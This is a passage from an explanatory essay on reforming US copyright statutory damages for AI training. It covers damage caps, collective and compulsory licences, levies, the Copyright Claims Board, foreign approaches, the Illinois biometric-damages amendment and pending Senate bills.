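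Other reformers want a cap on the total award. If the cap were 5% of yearly revenue, the developer would owe $50 million, which happens to equal the licence fees. A cap makes the worst case predictable, so a developer could take a doubtful fair use question to court without risking its business. Plaintiffs could also no longer force a settlement by threatening ruin.

But once a developer reaches the cap, copying more works adds nothing to what it owes. If it copied five million works instead of 500,000, it would still owe $50 million, or $10 per work. A startup with no revenue would owe nothing, however much it copied. The EU's AI Act avoids that problem by capping fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A copyright cap could likewise have a floor, such as twice the licence fees, which would be $100 million here. That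 would keep the total in proportion to the number of works and answer most of the cheap-licence objection.

### Licences and levies

The designs described so far all require a lawsuit. Developers could instead pay owners through a licence that covers a whole category of works. In voluntary collective licensing, owners authorize an organization to sell one licence for all their works, as many do for photocopying. If 500,000 works were available this way for $50 million, a developer would need one contract instead of thousands.

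That is still a lot of money. For comparison, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for a hearing at Stanford, cites an estimate that the computation to train GPT-4 cost $63 million. The developer might prefer to pay for fewer works, and a market is supposed to allow that choice.

Collective licensing also affects fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted the loss of photocopying fees against an oil company partly because a collective licence was available. If developers can easily buy a similar licence for training, they will find it harder to argue that unlicensed copying doesn't harm the market. Copyright owners could then use statutory damages to penalise companies that refuse to pay for a licence.

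A voluntary licence covers only owners who join. Under a compulsory licence, owners have to allow the use and a public body usually sets the price. Music streaming services had been playing songs without knowing who owned them and faced large claims for statutory damages. In 2018 Congress created a compulsory blanket licence for them and protected them from those damages for past streaming if they handed over the royalties they owed. In 2021 the services paid about $424 million in royalties that they had been unable to match to owners.

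A similar law would let the developer pay $50 million for its past copying and continue. No one could threaten the developer with ruin, and lawyers would have no statutory awards to pursue. The law would also avoid the difficulty of ordering a company to stop using particular works when, according to the California Legislature, there seems to be no practical way to remove a work from a trained model.

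However, a compulsory licence that covered past piracy would be the cheap licence that owners fear. A developer that took the works and waited for Congress to act would have paid the same $50 million as one that had bought licences in advance. A surcharge for past copying could make the first developer pay more, but it wouldn't help authors who object to AI training at any price, because they would still lose the right to refuse.

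A levy is a charge on a product or business, with the proceeds going to copyright owners as a group. Since 1992, US makers of certain digital audio recorders have paid 2% of the price to the music industry, and in return copyright owners can't sue people for using the recorders to copy music for themselves. A 5% levy on the developer's revenue would raise $50 million a year. Unlike capped damages, the levy would be due every year, and no one would have to prove infringement.

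Dividing the money would be difficult. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on roughly 10 trillion words, according to the California Legislature. If $50 million were split equally among those words, the author of a 100,000-word novel would get 50 cents. To divide it any other way, someone would have to decide that a novel deserves more per word than a forum post, and each industry would lobby for its own share.

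A levy also doesn't discourage a developer from copying one more work, because the charge depends on revenue. If the levy replaces the right to sue, a developer that buys its books pays the same levy as one that pirates them. If it doesn't replace that right, developers will pay the levy and still face statutory damages.

### The Copyright Claims Board

The U.S. Department of Commerce suggested in 2016 that a small-claims tribunal with capped awards could address some concerns about suits against individuals. Congress created such a tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board, in 2020, and it opened two years later as part of the Copyright Office. It costs $100 to bring a claim, people can represent themselves, and cases take place online. The Board can award statutory damages of up to $15,000 for a work registered in time and $7,500 for one registered late. It can't award more than $30,000 in total,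 even for willful infringement.

This suits the dispute between the photographer and the shop because both can afford to take part and neither normally has to pay the other's lawyer. The rules also discourage trolling by limiting each claimant to 30 cases a year and letting the Board ban claimants who repeatedly act in bad faith. But the $750 minimum still applies to photographs registered in time, and a shop that ignores the notice can lose by default.

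The Board would have almost no effect on the AI developer, because participation is voluntary. The developer can opt out within 60 days, and the owner must then sue in federal court or give up. The Board also doesn't allow class actions. If the owners of all 500,000 works filed separate claims, the filing fees alone would be $50 million, as much as the licences would have cost.

Requiring companies to participate would help individual authors, but it could conflict with the right to a jury that the Supreme Court recognized in *Feltner*. Congress avoided that problem by letting defendants opt out.

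### What other countries do and propose

Few countries would apply anything like the American range to this developer. Most have no statutory damages for copyright, and the United States was the first to set them as a range, according to Samuelson and colleagues. Samuelson (2013) writes that the United States is "mostly in strange company" among the countries that have them, since few of the others have strong copyright industries. This weakens the claim that publishing and music need statutory damages to survive, but American owners might still need them, because courts elsewhere also differ in who pays legal fees and how easily owners can prove a loss.

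In the EU, an owner can ordinarily claim the actual loss or a lump sum based on at least the licence fee. The developer would owe about $50 million, or $100 million under Poland's rule. English courts also often use the licence fee and can add to it when the infringement is flagrant.

Foreign proposals for AI concentrate on whether developers need permission and how they should pay for it:

| Place | Position on AI training | What the developer might pay |
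|---|---|---|
| EU | A 2019 directive allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner opts out, but lawyers dispute how far it covers generative AI | Nothing for works without an opt-out, if the exception applies |
| UK | The government proposed a similar opt-out in 2024, then backed away after writers and musicians protested | The licence fee, if a court finds infringement |
| India | A government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025, with royalties based on revenue | $50 million a year if the rate were 5% |
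| Australia | The government ruled out an exception for text and data mining in October 2025 and began considering paid collective licences | Whatever the licence costs |

India's proposal differs most from American law. Copyright owners could not refuse to let developers train on their works, and one central body would collect royalties and distribute them to the owners. The committee left the rate to another government body and did not itself propose 5%. Developers would get legal certainty and Indian authors would get paid without suing, but both would be bound by a rate that neither had agreed to. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented because it wanted an exception that let developers train for free.

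Some members of the European Parliament have proposed that courts presume a developer used a work if the developer fails to disclose its training data properly. The developer would then have to prove that it had not used the work. Owners would be more likely to win, but the award would not increase. In Australia, Harfield reports that opposition to an AI copyright proposal was growing in November 2026.

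A country also needs a way to combine small claims. Chinese law allows representatives to sue for a large group, but they need the group's consent to settle. Lou proposes that courts treat owners as consenting if they receive notice and don't opt out, as courts already treat investors in some securities cases. Without such a rule, a developer facing 500,000 claims for $100 each may never have to pay most of them.

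### What happened when Illinois stopped counting every scan

Illinois has scaled back the fixed damages available under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 because the totals became excessive. The act requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving harm.

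Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use a company computer. She sued on behalf of up to 9,500 workers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated it could owe more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker. The majority replied that trial judges could award less, and asked the legislature to clarify its intent.

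In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Under that rule, White Castle, with 9,500 workers, would have owed at most $47.5 million, or $9.5 million if it had only been negligent. It settled that year for about $9.4 million, close to the negligence figure. The parties evidently did not expect a court to award $17 billion.

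The change did not end these suits. A class of 1,000 workers can still claim $1 million to $5 million, which is enough to interest a law firm. The change also matters less in cases where lawyers already counted violations per person. In 2022, for example, a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers, and at $5,000 each the award came to $228 million. The judge later set the damages aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

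It is hard to tell how much the amendment itself has reduced filings or settlements. The same law let companies obtain consent by electronic signature, which made violations easier to avoid. Many employers had also changed their practices after years of lawsuits. Federal judges disagreed at first about whether the limit applied to scans from before August 2024, so some plaintiffs could still threaten to seek damages for every scan.

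Illinois is a better precedent for reforming the damages for removing copyright management information (CMI) than for reforming the per-work rule. US copyright law already allows only one award per work, even for a million copies of one song, much as Illinois now allows only one per person. But it has no such limit for CMI. If the developer's model reproduced each of the 500,000 works 100 times without the author's name, and a court counted each copy as a violation, the minimum damages would be $125 billion. Allowing one CMI award per work would reduce that to $1.25 billion, which is still more than the developer's yearly revenue.

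### Bills in Congress

Two bills would add new fixed damages for AI. One of them, U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), covers imitations of people and would leave the damages for training on copyrighted works as they are. Its stated aim is to protect "the voice and visual likeness of individuals". Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill in June. It is now on the Senate's calendar, so the full Senate can vote on it.

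PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, describes three levels of damages. An individual would owe $5,000 for each work that contains an unauthorized replica. An online service would owe $25,000 per work if it made a good-faith effort to comply, or $5,000 per instance, up to $750,000, if it did not comply. The injured person could instead claim actual damages plus the profits from the replica.

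The third level counts by violation but limits the total. Suppose a service refuses to take down a fake recording of a singer, and 500,000 users each receive a copy. If each copy counted as a violation, the service would owe $2.5 billion without the limit. With the limit, it would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 copies and owe nothing for the rest. This prevents a ruinous total, but a service that has already reached the limit has no financial reason to stop, apart from a possible court order.

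The bill would also make anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice liable for at least $25,000, or actual damages plus legal fees. This could discourage trolls from sending notices in bulk, but only when someone can prove that they knew a notice was false. A false notice sent because of a careless software match would probably not be penalized.

Trendacosta (2026) argues in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms from AI replicas. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also expects it to push platforms into removing lawful content, according to S&P Global. The damages make that likely, because a platform could owe $25,000 or more for wrongly keeping a replica but usually loses very little by wrongly removing a parody.

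The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that uses their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without their express consent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in July 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. People who sue could claim the greatest of their actual damages, three times the company's profits from the use, or $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

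If a court awarded $1,000 for each work, the developer would owe at least $500 million, a third more than the present minimum. Owners would also not have to register their works, which is the larger change. If the developer had also copied 4.5 million unregistered works, the minimum would rise to $5 billion. Authors who now get nothing because their publishers never registered their books would have a useful claim. But so would the owners of millions of web pages worth a dollar or less, and a $1,000 award would exceed their losses by even more than $750 does.

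The TRAIN Act, another Senate bill from July 2025, would instead make copying easier to discover. A copyright owner with a good-faith belief that a developer had used their work could subpoena its training records, and a court could presume copying if the developer refused. Under the deterrence formula, better detection reduces the award needed to deter copying. If the bill raised the chance that an infringing developer pays from one in three to two in three, the right total for the 500,000 works would fall from $150 million to $75 million. AI companies would probably object that the records are trade secrets, and the subpoenas would give bulk claimants a cheap way to look for targets.
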